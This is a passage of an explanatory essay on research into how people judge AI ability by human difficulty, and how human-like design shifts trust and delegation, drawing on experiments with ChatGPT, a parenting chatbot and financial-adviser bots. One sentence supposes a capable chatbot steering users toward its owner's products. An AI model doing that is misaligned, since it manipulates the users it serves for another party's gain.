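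Each extra 10 points of difficulty lowered predictions by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. Participants may have predicted a smaller drop for ChatGPT because they thought it was good at mathematics, since able students' scores fall less as questions get harder. In that case, the difference would not show that people project about half of human difficulty onto AI. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their predictions about people fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as the predictions about ChatGPT, so participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a very good student.

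The researchers next tested how people learn from ChatGPT's performance. Participants saw its answer to one question, then revised their prediction about a second, hard question. The researchers estimated that seeing ChatGPT solve one of the questions hardest for people raised predictions by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy question lowered predictions by an estimated 5 points or so more than seeing it fail a hard one.

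Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call this a bias. A typical user doesn't know what a system was trained on, and human performance is the best-known guide available. Someone who ignored it and learned about each kind of task separately would eventually have more accurate beliefs, but might take much longer and miss the benefits in the meantime. Whether projection is worthwhile depends on how closely AI performance follows what people find difficult, and ChatGPT's performance on these questions did not follow it at all.

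### Why the model leads to all or nothing

The second part of their theory is about a firm with easy tasks and hard tasks, which can give either kind to people or to AI. The firm knows how well its people do, but it sees the AI's results only on the tasks it hands over. It also projects fully, with *λ* = 1. Dreyfuss and Raux look for arrangements that can last, which economists call Berk-Nash equilibria. In these, the firm's choice is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the best explanation it can find for the results of that choice. The firm can stay in one even if its belief is wrong, because it considers only explanations in which the AI has one level of ability on the human scale.

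In their delegation experiment, people solve 78 percent of the easy tasks and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66 percent of both. If the firm uses the logistic curve common in educational testing, it assumes that moving from an easy task to a hard one divides everybody's odds of success by the same number. People's odds fall from about 3.5 to 1 down to 0.3 to 1, so that number is about 12.

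If the firm starts by giving the AI only hard tasks, it sees a success rate of 66 percent, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 12 gives predicted odds of 23 to 1 on the easy tasks, a success rate of 96 percent. People succeed at only 78 percent of the easy tasks, so the firm hands those over as well.

If it starts with only the easy tasks, it sees the AI do worse than its people. It divides the AI's odds of success on those tasks by 12 and expects the AI to solve 14 percent of the hard tasks, where people solve 23 percent. It then gives up on the AI and never learns that the AI would have solved 66 percent of the hard tasks.

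Once the AI does both kinds of task, the firm sees it solve 66 percent of each, which no single level of ability can produce. The closest fit is a level of ability that would solve 90 percent of the easy tasks and 42 percent of the hard ones. Both rates are higher than the human rates, so the firm keeps using the AI for both, and the people who were better than the AI at the easy tasks stay idle.

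This is why Dreyfuss and Raux can prove that a fully projecting firm never settles on using AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be most profitable. Such a firm can always go on using no AI, because if it never tries AI, it gets no evidence against its pessimism. With the logistic curve and equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it can also go on using AI for everything whenever the AI's average success rate is above the human average, which is 50.5 percent in this example.

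As AI improves, the same logic makes firms adopt it too slowly and then use it for too much. An AI that solves 60 percent of the hard tasks and 30 percent of the easy ones averages 45 percent, so the firm rejects it, although it is far better than people at the hard tasks. A later version that solves 40 percent of the hard tasks and 70 percent of the easy ones averages 55 percent, so the firm can end up using it for everything, although people are still better at the easy tasks.

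### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux expected that a more human-like presentation would make people project more, and so lead more of them to use AI for everything. To test this, they gave each participant 60 problems, half easy for people (marked blue) and half hard (marked green). For each problem, the participant chose a human or an AI to solve it, then learned whether the answer was right. At the end, the participant made a single, better-paid decision about who would solve ten more problems of each colour.

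Half of the participants read about "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The researchers wrote about Morgan in the active voice. The other half read about a "black box", with verbs in the passive voice and no reference to anything human. The success rates were the ones above, so with equal numbers of each kind the choices are easy to compare:

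| Final decision | Average success |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 72% |
| AI for everything | 66% |
| People for everything | 50.5% |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 44.5% |

In the Morgan group, 34 percent chose AI for everything, compared with 15 percent in the black-box group. In the Morgan group 55 percent made the best choice, while 73 percent did in the black-box group.

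The groups had only 59 and 58 people. About 20 people in one group and 9 in the other handed everything to the AI, while about 32 and 42, respectively, chose the best split. The AI was ChatGPT 3.5, which was obsolete by the time the paper appeared.

All the percentages above come from the second of two samples. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for 300 to 320 participants. He predicted more full adoption and fewer optimal choices under the human-like presentation, and expected the difference in optimal choices to be smaller than the difference in full adoption. Dreyfuss and Raux first ran the experiment with 309 people. The black box reduced full adoption, as predicted, but did not increase the share who chose best. They suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, since nobody had to solve any. So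 they recruited a second, smaller sample and told these participants that blue problems came from grade school and green ones from high school. The black box reduced full adoption in both samples but improved choices only in the second.

The black box may also have differed from the human-like AI in more than its lack of human traits. Raux's plan mentions participants who might "suspect the black box to be an AI", which implies that the instructions did not call it one. If so, the experiment compared a human-like AI with an unidentified device, and participants' existing beliefs about AI could explain some of the difference. Participants did expect less of the black box from the start, but when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those initial expectations, the gap in full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points.

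The participants' stated beliefs are the best evidence of projection. In the Morgan group, people who expected a high success rate on easy problems tended to expect one on hard problems too. This link was weaker in the black-box group and had vanished by the end, as people learned to judge the two colours separately.

Even with Morgan, most people settled on the mixed arrangement that a fully projecting firm would never keep. The theorem describes an extreme case, and the experiment helped participants avoid it because they saw problems already sorted by colour and learned after every choice whether it had worked. An office manager gets tasks that nobody has sorted and may not hear about a mistake until months later.

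The mistake also had little effect on success rates. If everyone who chose neither the best split nor full adoption had refused the AI, the average success rate of the final decisions would have been 67.6 percent in the Morgan group and 68.5 percent in the black-box group, a difference of less than one correct answer in a hundred. With success rates like these, human-like presentation can change what many people hand over while making little difference to the results.

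### A parenting chatbot's strange mistakes

Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster, offers a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dewey matches each question to a prepared one whose answer the staff have checked, rather than composing answers freely, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice on a different question.

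Some of these failures look more sensible than others. When asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain whether the seat belongs in the front or the back, or recommend a baby food. Neither reply helps, but a distracted person could have given the first, while it is hard to imagine anyone giving the second.

Dreyfuss and Raux read about 2,200 real conversations and found around 40 pairs of answers in which Dewey misunderstood the same question in different ways. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question that way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding was clearly more reasonable than the other.

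In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three conversations in which Dewey had been helpful, followed by two failures. The failures were reasonable for half of the parents and unreasonable for the other half. Unreasonable failures reduced trust by 75 percent more than reasonable ones did, and reduced estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more. When the parents could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable failures chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the parents who had seen reasonable failures asked Dewey a question, compared with 1.3 percent of the others. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

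Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the difference between them cannot reflect a difference in its quality. Users rate most of its answers as very useful. Other researchers have found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and Dreyfuss and Raux add that the kind of error matters. Strange errors may be less dangerous because they are easier to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong, but may miss a plausible misunderstanding. In the delegation rule, *E* is the harm from errors that people miss, and by that measure the parents may have been most put off by the mistakes least likely to hurt them.

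### Better on every question and worse in use

Developers usually compare models by their average score on a fixed set of questions. If *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 when model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 when it does not, the score is the sum of *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over all questions, where *p*(*x*) is each question's share of the test. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that outside a test, people choose the questions, and they choose them partly by what they think the model can do. The performance that counts is then

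∑<sub>*x*</sub> *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of the delegated work that consists of question *x*, given that people are using model *f*. A new model changes both parts of the product. It may answer more questions correctly and also attract questions that it gets wrong.

Their example uses two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user tries the weaker model, sees its limits, and gives it only arithmetic. The user then sees the stronger model handle multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all of mathematics.

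Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model answers 100 questions, all correctly. The stronger one answers 300 and gets 200 right, so its success rate in use is only 67 percent, although it is at least as good on every question. If a right answer is worth *V* to the user, a wrong one does harm *E* and an unanswered question is worth nothing, the weaker model's answers are worth 100*V* in total and the stronger one's are worth 200*V* − 100*E*. The user is therefore worse off with the stronger model when *E* is greater than *V*.

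Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on Prolific to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds.

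People therefore don't treat everything an AI does as evidence of one general ability. Dreyfuss and Raux think the finding fits their model if people see some abilities as closely related, such as mathematics and physics, and others as only distantly related, such as mathematics and literature. Projection would then cause most of its harm within a field, where users feel justified in generalising.

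Vafa and colleagues used the judgments to estimate which questions people would give to various models and how well those models would answer them. When mistakes did little harm, larger models did better. When mistakes did serious harm, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short exchange would leave people overconfident about them. This was a simulation built on real judgments, and no participant handed over any work. Dreyfuss and Raux cite some evidence from actual work, a field experiment in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task well.

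### Beliefs that travel from one task to the next

People in these studies judged a system on one subject or on isolated pairs of questions. Most users now use the same chatbot for very different tasks, often in one sitting. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed constant within each one. In each of 30 trials, participants either accepted the AI's output or relied on themselves.

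Participants carried some of their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If one participant finished a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate than another participant did, they began the next task 3 to 4 points more optimistic. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If the results warranted a drop from 80 to 60 percent, the typical participant would have stopped near 70. A good experience with an AI's grammar help can therefore inflate someone's trust in its travel advice, and a few bad itineraries may not be enough to correct it.

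Biswas and colleagues regard a full reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The same company built the system and tested it for all of these tasks, so success at one is at least weak evidence about the others. Participants could not know that the researchers had set the accuracies separately. By carrying over a third of a difference in belief, they were more cautious than the firm in Dreyfuss and Raux's theorem, which carries over all of it. Their slow correction is harder to defend, because by then they had direct evidence about the current task.

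Biswas and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. This helps explain why Chen, Kim and colleagues' companion video barely affected reliance, even though it changed beliefs about whether a language model has a mind. Delegation seems to depend more directly on how often people expect the AI to be right, and human projection affects that expectation even when people don't believe the AI has a mind.

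### Where the weak spots are

One way to guess where an AI will fail is to look at what people find hard. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, considers a user who knows how good a system is on average but not where its weak spots are. He compares the system to a bridge with unevenly spaced supports. The supports are tasks the AI has mastered, and the planks between them sag more when the gap is longer. If gaps of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average gap is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the distance on the long gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the 5-metre average.

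In the full model the supports are placed at random, with an average of *d* per unit of distance. The expected squared error, averaged over a gap of length *X*, is *X*/6. The average gap has length 1/*d*, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length 2/*d*, because longer gaps contain more tasks. A user who cannot see the gaps therefore faces an average squared error of 1/(3*d*), and should use the AI only if the stakes are low enough for that error to be acceptable.

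The warning about averages applies only to tests that contain too few tasks from the areas where the AI is weak. The 5-metre figure comes from giving every gap equal weight, whatever its length. A benchmark that included tasks in the proportions in which users encounter them would give the 6.8-metre figure instead.

Gans argues that making models larger raises their reliability everywhere without making it more even. In his example, doubling the number of supports shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the long ones. This unevenness stops mattering for a person who can tolerate gaps of 6 metres, who is now safe everywhere and no longer needs a map. Someone with higher stakes, who can tolerate only 3 metres, still needs to know where the long gaps are.

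Gans assumes that the pattern of unevenness stays the same as AI improves. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether it does. The method expresses a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, caps extreme values, and takes their spread across tasks. A model that is better than people by the same margin on every task gets zero, so a low value means that human strengths are a fair guide to the model's.

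In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages, which gives 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak. Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, which is how Morris and colleagues present them.

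On other visual tests from 2026, leading models could still do far worse than people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on 85 problems that involve inspecting an image piece by piece, such as counting tangled loops. Three people solved 96.1 percent on average. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 problems, or 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent, despite its strong results in reasoning and programming. None of the models counted the loops correctly in any of five attempts. The models also tended to succeed on different problems, so experience with one would have been a poor guide to another. Developers have since released stronger models.

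### Right once and right every time

In November 2026 researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a broader test of tasks that people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that was easy to explain, easy to solve without expertise, and surprising for a model to get wrong.

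The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to answer correctly across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The same five models could solve something in every family at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether but did not use it every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

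These figures make models look worse at easy tasks than they are in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts in May or June 2026, so the exam leaves out the many easy questions that every model got right. Models are also improving at the questions that remain, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam over the six months before its release.

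An AI that succeeds once may not succeed consistently, so judging it by human standards can mislead in another way. A person who can count the mugs in one photograph can count them in the next, barring a lapse of attention. A user who sees an AI do an easy job once may well assume it can do that job reliably. Dreyfuss and Raux's model is about how ability extends from one level of difficulty to another, but people may also expect human consistency from AI, and so give a single success too much weight.

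On some tasks, the mistakes people make are a fairly good guide to the mistakes AI will make. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fill-in-the-blank questions about everyday situations in which people and language models make some of the same mistakes. People who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when they saw it a second time, so their mistakes were not just lapses of attention. Different models also failed on much the same questions.

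### Whether projection costs less as models improve

As AI gets better at the tasks people find easy, one cost of projection disappears. In the experiment with Morgan, handing over everything was a mistake only because people beat the AI on easy problems, by 78 percent to 66. If the AI solved 95 percent of both kinds, the same choice would be the best one available:

| Final decision | AI solves 66% of each | AI solves 95% of each |
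|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 72% | 86.5% |
| AI for everything | 66% | 95% |
| People for everything | 50.5% | 50.5% |

People also lose more by refusing AI as it improves. Those who gave the older system none of the problems did 21.5 percentage points worse than the best choice, and with the better system they would do 44.5 points worse. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, this mistake can last indefinitely because people who do not use the AI never see it improve. Absurd failures are now rarer, so fewer users will meet one themselves, but reports of them spread widely. Kelly and colleagues began their work by collecting widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. Someone who has seen only those posts has seen the failures that, because of projection, most damage confidence in AI.

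Too much trust remains a danger where people almost never fail and a mistake is very expensive. In the office from the first section, where *V* is $100, *K* is $10 and *H* is $60, raising the cost of an error to $10,000 raises the break-even chance of success to 99.7 percent. An AI that is right 97 percent of the time would then lose the office an average of $213 per task, while staff would earn it $60. Yet a manager who has watched the AI solve difficult problems will find it hard to believe that it misreads one simple form in 33.

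Trying the AI out first might not reveal that it makes mistakes. If failures are independent, an AI with a 97 percent success rate has a 54 percent chance of completing 20 trial tasks without a mistake. The manager would need about 100 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake.

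## How human-like design changes trust and delegation

A manager who can't run 100 trials of an AI system may judge it partly by its appearance and manner. Developers give AI systems names, voices, faces and a friendly manner partly because they expect people to trust such systems more. The usual explanation is that human-like design leads people to attribute a mind to the system, which leads them to trust it and therefore to hand over work to it.

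If design changes delegation only by changing how much mind people attribute to a system, and through that their trust, its effect on delegation is the product of the effects at the three steps, which is small when each is modest. Suppose a new design raises attributed mind by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation at one step produces 0.4 at the next. Trust then rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 standard deviations and delegation by 0.064. Researchers would need about 3,800 people per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that change in delegation. A design can therefore make a system seem noticeably more human without visibly changing what people hand over to it.

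### Trust in competence and trust in good will

People's stated trust in AI does not always match their behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgments by about the same amount after hearing from either.

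People can also trust a system's competence (that it is reliable and accurate) and its good will (that it is ethical and sincere) to different degrees. An investor may think an adviser is skilled but suspect that she recommends whichever fund pays her the most commission. In another study in the same review, the better indicator of overall trust depended on the system: competence for Google Maps and morality for autonomous killer drones.

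Some philosophers argue that trust in an AI's good will is a conceptual mistake, because real trust depends on the other party's motives and software has none. They think people can only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as capable of good intentions, whether or not they should. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

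The philosophers' objection still matters in practice. Whether a chatbot serves its user's interests depends largely on how its maker trained it and makes money, and a warm manner is poor evidence about either. Good will also affects the delegation rule. If *p* is the chance of a result that is good for the user, a capable system that steers people toward its owner's products has a lower *p* than its ability suggests.

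Many experiments measure cognitive trust, which is close to trust in competence, and affective trust, which is a feeling of warmth and of being cared for. Affective trust usually goes with trust in good will, but someone can be fond of a chatbot without believing that it is honest.

### David, the financial adviser

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested how design affects both kinds of trust. They built eight versions of a chatbot that gave financial advice, one for each combination of three features: a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly manner with small talk or a distant, procedural one. The 1,256 participants, mostly Americans, each asked one version how to invest their savings and received a specific recommendation. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how human-like the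 chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow the advice.

The chatbot's friendly style raised perceived human-likeness the most, by 0.29 points. The photograph raised it by 0.20 points, and the name made no difference. The fully human-like version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one.

The designs had no reliable effect on trust in the chatbot's competence or on affective trust. Participants who found the chatbot more human-like trusted it more, whichever version they had used. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.22 points more trust in competence and 0.40 points more affective trust.

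The paper's abstract reports that human-likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust, but the results support this only for trust in competence. Affective trust went with slightly higher perceived risk in one analysis and had no reliable effect in another. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like thought the investment slightly riskier, by 0.084 points for each point of human-likeness. That figure combines two opposing parts:

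0.154 + 0.218 × (−0.320) = 0.084.

Each point of human-likeness went with 0.218 points more trust in competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link through competence, about 0.070 points less perceived risk for each point of human-likeness. Apart from that link, each point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Reani and colleagues suggest that a nearly human manner may cause unease, or that people may take friendliness as a sign that they are being sold something.

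The effect of a human-like adviser on perceived risk depended on people's financial knowledge. Among those who rated their knowledge as low, the effect through competence lowered perceived risk by 0.093 points, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Among those who rated it as high, the effect through competence lowered perceived risk by only 0.060 points, while the remaining effect raised it by 0.161. A human-like adviser may therefore slightly reassure novices and make knowledgeable people more wary. Both effects are small, since the whole model explained only 7 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

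Reani and colleagues randomized the chatbot's design but could not randomize how people perceived it. Someone who liked the recommendation may have rated the chatbot as both more human-like and more competent for that reason. Even if the whole chain is causal, switching from the fully machine-like version to the fully human-like one would raise trust in competence by about 0.57 × 0.22 = 0.12 points, which would lower perceived risk by 0.12 × 0.32, or 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. An effect that small would rarely change anyone's decision, though the experiment's null result does not rule it out, because with about 157 people per version it would probably have been missed.

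No participant invested any money, so the study measured stated trust and perceived risk but not delegation. It also does not show overtrust, because nobody established how risky the advice was, and a novice who worries less after talking to David may have been too worried before.

Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested the effect of voice in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, asking 2,165 Americans to use a simulated language model that either displayed only text or also spoke. According to Reani and colleagues, people who found the system more human-like also thought its information more accurate and saw less risk in being misinformed. This evidence also comes from people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on wrong information.

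### A mind that thinks and a mind that feels

People can credit a machine with reasoning and planning without crediting it with feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people to rate a model's mental capacities, then had them make decisions they could revise after seeing its advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model followed its advice more, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions and consciousness, followed it somewhat less.

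This may help explain why Chen and colleagues' companion video changed people's beliefs about language models but not how often they agreed with a model. The video had raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by the same amount. If people rely on a model more when they believe it is intelligent and less when they believe it has feelings, the two effects could have cancelled out. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Colombatto and colleagues also found only correlations, so taking advice from models may have led people to regard them as intelligent.

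How much feeling people want from a chatbot depends on the task. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt's 2026 dissertation from Karlsruhe, reports three experiments on this. In one, 113 people chose between a plain chatbot and one that said "I", greeted the user, expressed concern and used emoticons. The human-like version was chosen by 63 percent for discussing mental-health problems, but by only 30 percent for controlling a home's lighting and heating. In another, 153 people said which capacities they would need in a partner for various tasks. They wanted a partner with more capacity to feel when the task was a mental-health or moral question than when it was coding or looking things up (4.14 against 3.36 on a seven-point scale), but they wanted the same high capacity to think for both kinds of task. These answers show what people prefer, which may differ from what they would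 hand over.

In the third experiment, 179 students used ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, for all four kinds of task. They attributed slightly more mind to it when discussing mental health and morality, yet they trusted it 0.16 points less. It would be easy to conclude that human-likeness lowers trust, but Hüholt's analysis points the other way. The nature of the task lowered trust by 0.22 points, and the additional mind that students saw in ChatGPT made up about 0.06 of that. (The dissertation gives a total of 624 participants for the three experiments, but the samples add up to 445, or 642 with a preliminary survey.)

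Students who saw ChatGPT as more able to think had more trust in both its competence and its goodwill, while those who saw it as more able to feel had more trust only in its goodwill. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an emotionally expressive design would do little to increase trust in a tax program, where users mainly need the right number, and more to increase trust in a chatbot that people confide in.

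ChatGPT used about four times as much emotional language in the mental-health and moral discussions as in the other tasks, but that did not explain why students attributed more feeling to it. Its language also became less analytical, so students considered it less capable of thinking. Sympathetic wording may therefore make people trust a system somewhat less if it replaces visible reasoning.

The students could not refuse to use ChatGPT, so their answers show how much they said they trusted it, not whether they would choose to delegate to it. The researchers also did not compare trust with the quality of ChatGPT's answers, and students who were wary of an old model's moral advice may have been right.

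### What happens when people can hand over a task

Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, measured delegation in a game where the best choice could be calculated. Participants looked for valuable cards among 35. Without a successful search, they got a card worth 10 tokens, with each token worth 10 cents. They could pay to search for a card worth 40 tokens themselves, or let an assistant search for free, but the assistant always picked a card worth 24 tokens.

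A participant who searched chose the chance of success, *q*, and paid 25*q*² tokens for it. The expected payoff was

40*q* + 10(1 − *q*) − 25*q*²,

which is highest at *q* = 0.6, where it equals 19 tokens. An assistant that succeeds with probability *a* brings in 24*a* + 10(1 − *a*), or 10 + 14*a*. Delegating is therefore better on average when *a* is above 9/14, about 64 percent. Each participant played ten rounds with an assistant that succeeded 80 percent of the time, worth 21.2 tokens a round, and ten with one that succeeded 60 percent of the time, worth 18.4.

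The assistant was called Jennifer, Charles or nothing at all. For some of the 660 participants it was a computer program, and for others it was a person whose choices the researchers had recorded earlier. The names changed nothing about how well it searched. The table gives the share of rounds in which people delegated:

| Assistant | No name | Jennifer | Charles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 80% success | 74.1% | 69.6% | 67.7% |
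| Program, 60% success | 62.5% | 62.4% | 57.7% |
| Person, 80% success | 63.0% | 69.4% | 69.0% |
| Person, 60% success | 53.2% | 53.9% | 61.7% |

A name made people less willing to delegate to the good program and more willing to delegate to an equally good person. Participants did best on average by always delegating to the good program, so on these figures human-like design caused some undertrust.

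The evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests, because each person made ten related choices. When Yang and colleagues allowed for this, the differences for the good program could have been due to chance. The clearest remaining effect of a name was among women, who delegated to the weak program about 13 percentage points less often when it was called Charles. Men did not respond reliably to any of the names. In a second study with 637 people, the program's name did not change how helpful and competent participants thought it was, so any effect on delegation probably did not come from beliefs about competence.

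Participants also handed about 60 percent of rounds to the weak program, although searching at the best level would have earned them more on average. This was not necessarily overtrust. The expected payoff from searching is 19 − 25(*q* − 0.6)² tokens, where *q* is the chosen chance of success, and the weak program's is 18.4. Delegating therefore lowered the expected payoff by at most 0.6 tokens a round, and it raised it for anyone who would have chosen a 40 or 80 percent chance of success, which yields only 18. Searching was also riskier. Even at the best level, it left people with a single token 40 percent of the time, while the assistant never brought in fewer than 10, so a cautious person could sensibly delegate.

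These excuses do not apply to people who refused the good program, which paid more on average and carried less risk. The game is therefore better evidence of undertrust than of overtrust.

### Writing with a human-like assistant

Human-like design had a clearer effect on delegation in a study of writing. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* reports a survey and an experiment. In the survey, 1,007 Americans said how much help they would want from AI with personal and professional writing tasks. Those who found AI more trustworthy and more human-like were willing to delegate more, while how intelligent they found it made no separate difference.

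The survey's analysis considered intelligence and trustworthiness together, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with Colombatto and colleagues' finding that attributing intelligence to an AI was associated with taking its advice. If people delegate to an intelligent system because they find it trustworthy, such an analysis would show an effect of trustworthiness but no separate effect of intelligence.

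Unlike the survey, which measured intentions, the experiment measured what people did. Its 397 participants wrote personal and professional texts with AI systems that were human-like to different degrees. Participants with a more human-like system found it more trustworthy and intelligent. They also sent it more prompts and kept more of its text, especially in professional writing. So human-like design can increase how much work people hand over, at least when they are writing with a chatbot and can read everything it produces.

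People may have kept more text for reasons other than trusting the system or thinking it had a mind. A chatty system invites replies, and someone who sends more prompts has more text to choose from. Keeping more text is also overtrust only if the writer would have done better without it.

People in the experiment did, however, underestimate how much of the text came from the AI, and the error was larger when the AI was more human-like. A consultant who believes she wrote most of a report may see less need to check it. She may also sign it in good faith when much of it is not hers.

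### Money, advice and explanations

Some researchers measure trust in AI with a game in which participants decide how much money to send to a partner, who then decides how much to give back. For *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, Sun, Xu and Xu ran this game with 160 people in a laboratory in China and 160 Americans online. Participants trusted humanoid AIs more than other AIs, and trusted AIs more when they were presented as members of the participants' own group. The return depends on the partner's choice rather than skill, so the game tests something like trust in good will. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. It is hard to say how much someone ought to send to a partner with no use for money, so a larger payment is evidence of more trust but not of overtrust.

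Human-like presentation may also affect whose advice people take. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes two studies of investment decisions. In the first, people were more likely to switch their choice when the advice came from their romantic partner than when it came from an AI, and affective trust explained this better than cognitive trust. In the second, with 298 people, a human-like AI could match the partner in trust. This does not show that such trust is appropriate, because a romantic partner is not necessarily a good judge of investments.

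Designers often add both explanations and human-like features, assuming that each will increase trust. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the combination in *Trust Formation in AI Delegation* and got opposite results in two experiments. In an online experiment with 900 people, human-like features reduced trust in an agent that explained itself. In a laboratory eye-tracking experiment with 57 people, participants most trusted the agent that had both explanations and human-like features.

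Li and colleagues attribute the difference to engagement. They say people who think carefully about the task can use the explanation and the social features together, while for less attentive people one interferes with the other. That is plausible, but the laboratory group was small. If the researchers divided it among four designs, each had only about 14 people, and a few unusually trusting participants could have changed how the designs ranked. Laboratory participants also differ from people who take online surveys, and they know someone is watching.

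Both results show how much people trusted the agent, but not whether it deserved that trust. *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks* (Deng, Li and Zhang, 2024) is a registered plan for what appears to be the same project. It lists "objective" and "subjective" trust as separate outcomes and includes a trust game, which measures behaviour but still differs from letting an agent spend one's money in a shop.

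### When a failure feels like betrayal

Human-like design might backfire by making a system's possible failures seem worse. A driver whose satnav sends her down a closed road is annoyed, but if a friend sent her there knowing it was closed, she would also feel betrayed. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* sets out a theory that people expect to feel similarly betrayed if an AI that seems to think and choose for itself fails them. A name, a gender and a voice can make a system seem more capable and benevolent, but the expected hurt can outweigh that gain.

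The delegation rule can include this as an extra cost, *B*, which people expect to feel when the system lets them down. Delegation is then worthwhile when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)(*E* + *B*) − *K* > *H*,

and the break-even chance of success becomes (*H* + *E* + *B* + *K*) / (*V* + *E* + *B*). For the contract summary, the break-even point without *B* was 92.5 percent. If the manager would pay $100 to avoid feeling betrayed, it rises to 94 percent. A manager who believes that a plain program is right 93 percent of the time would use it. She would refuse a human-like version unless its design also persuaded her that it was right more than 94 percent of the time.

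People could then rate a human-like system as more competent and still delegate less to it. An experiment that measured only trust in competence would miss this. Whether the refusal counts as undertrust depends on whose interests matter. The manager's feelings are a real burden to her, but her employer just loses money when she turns down a program worth using.

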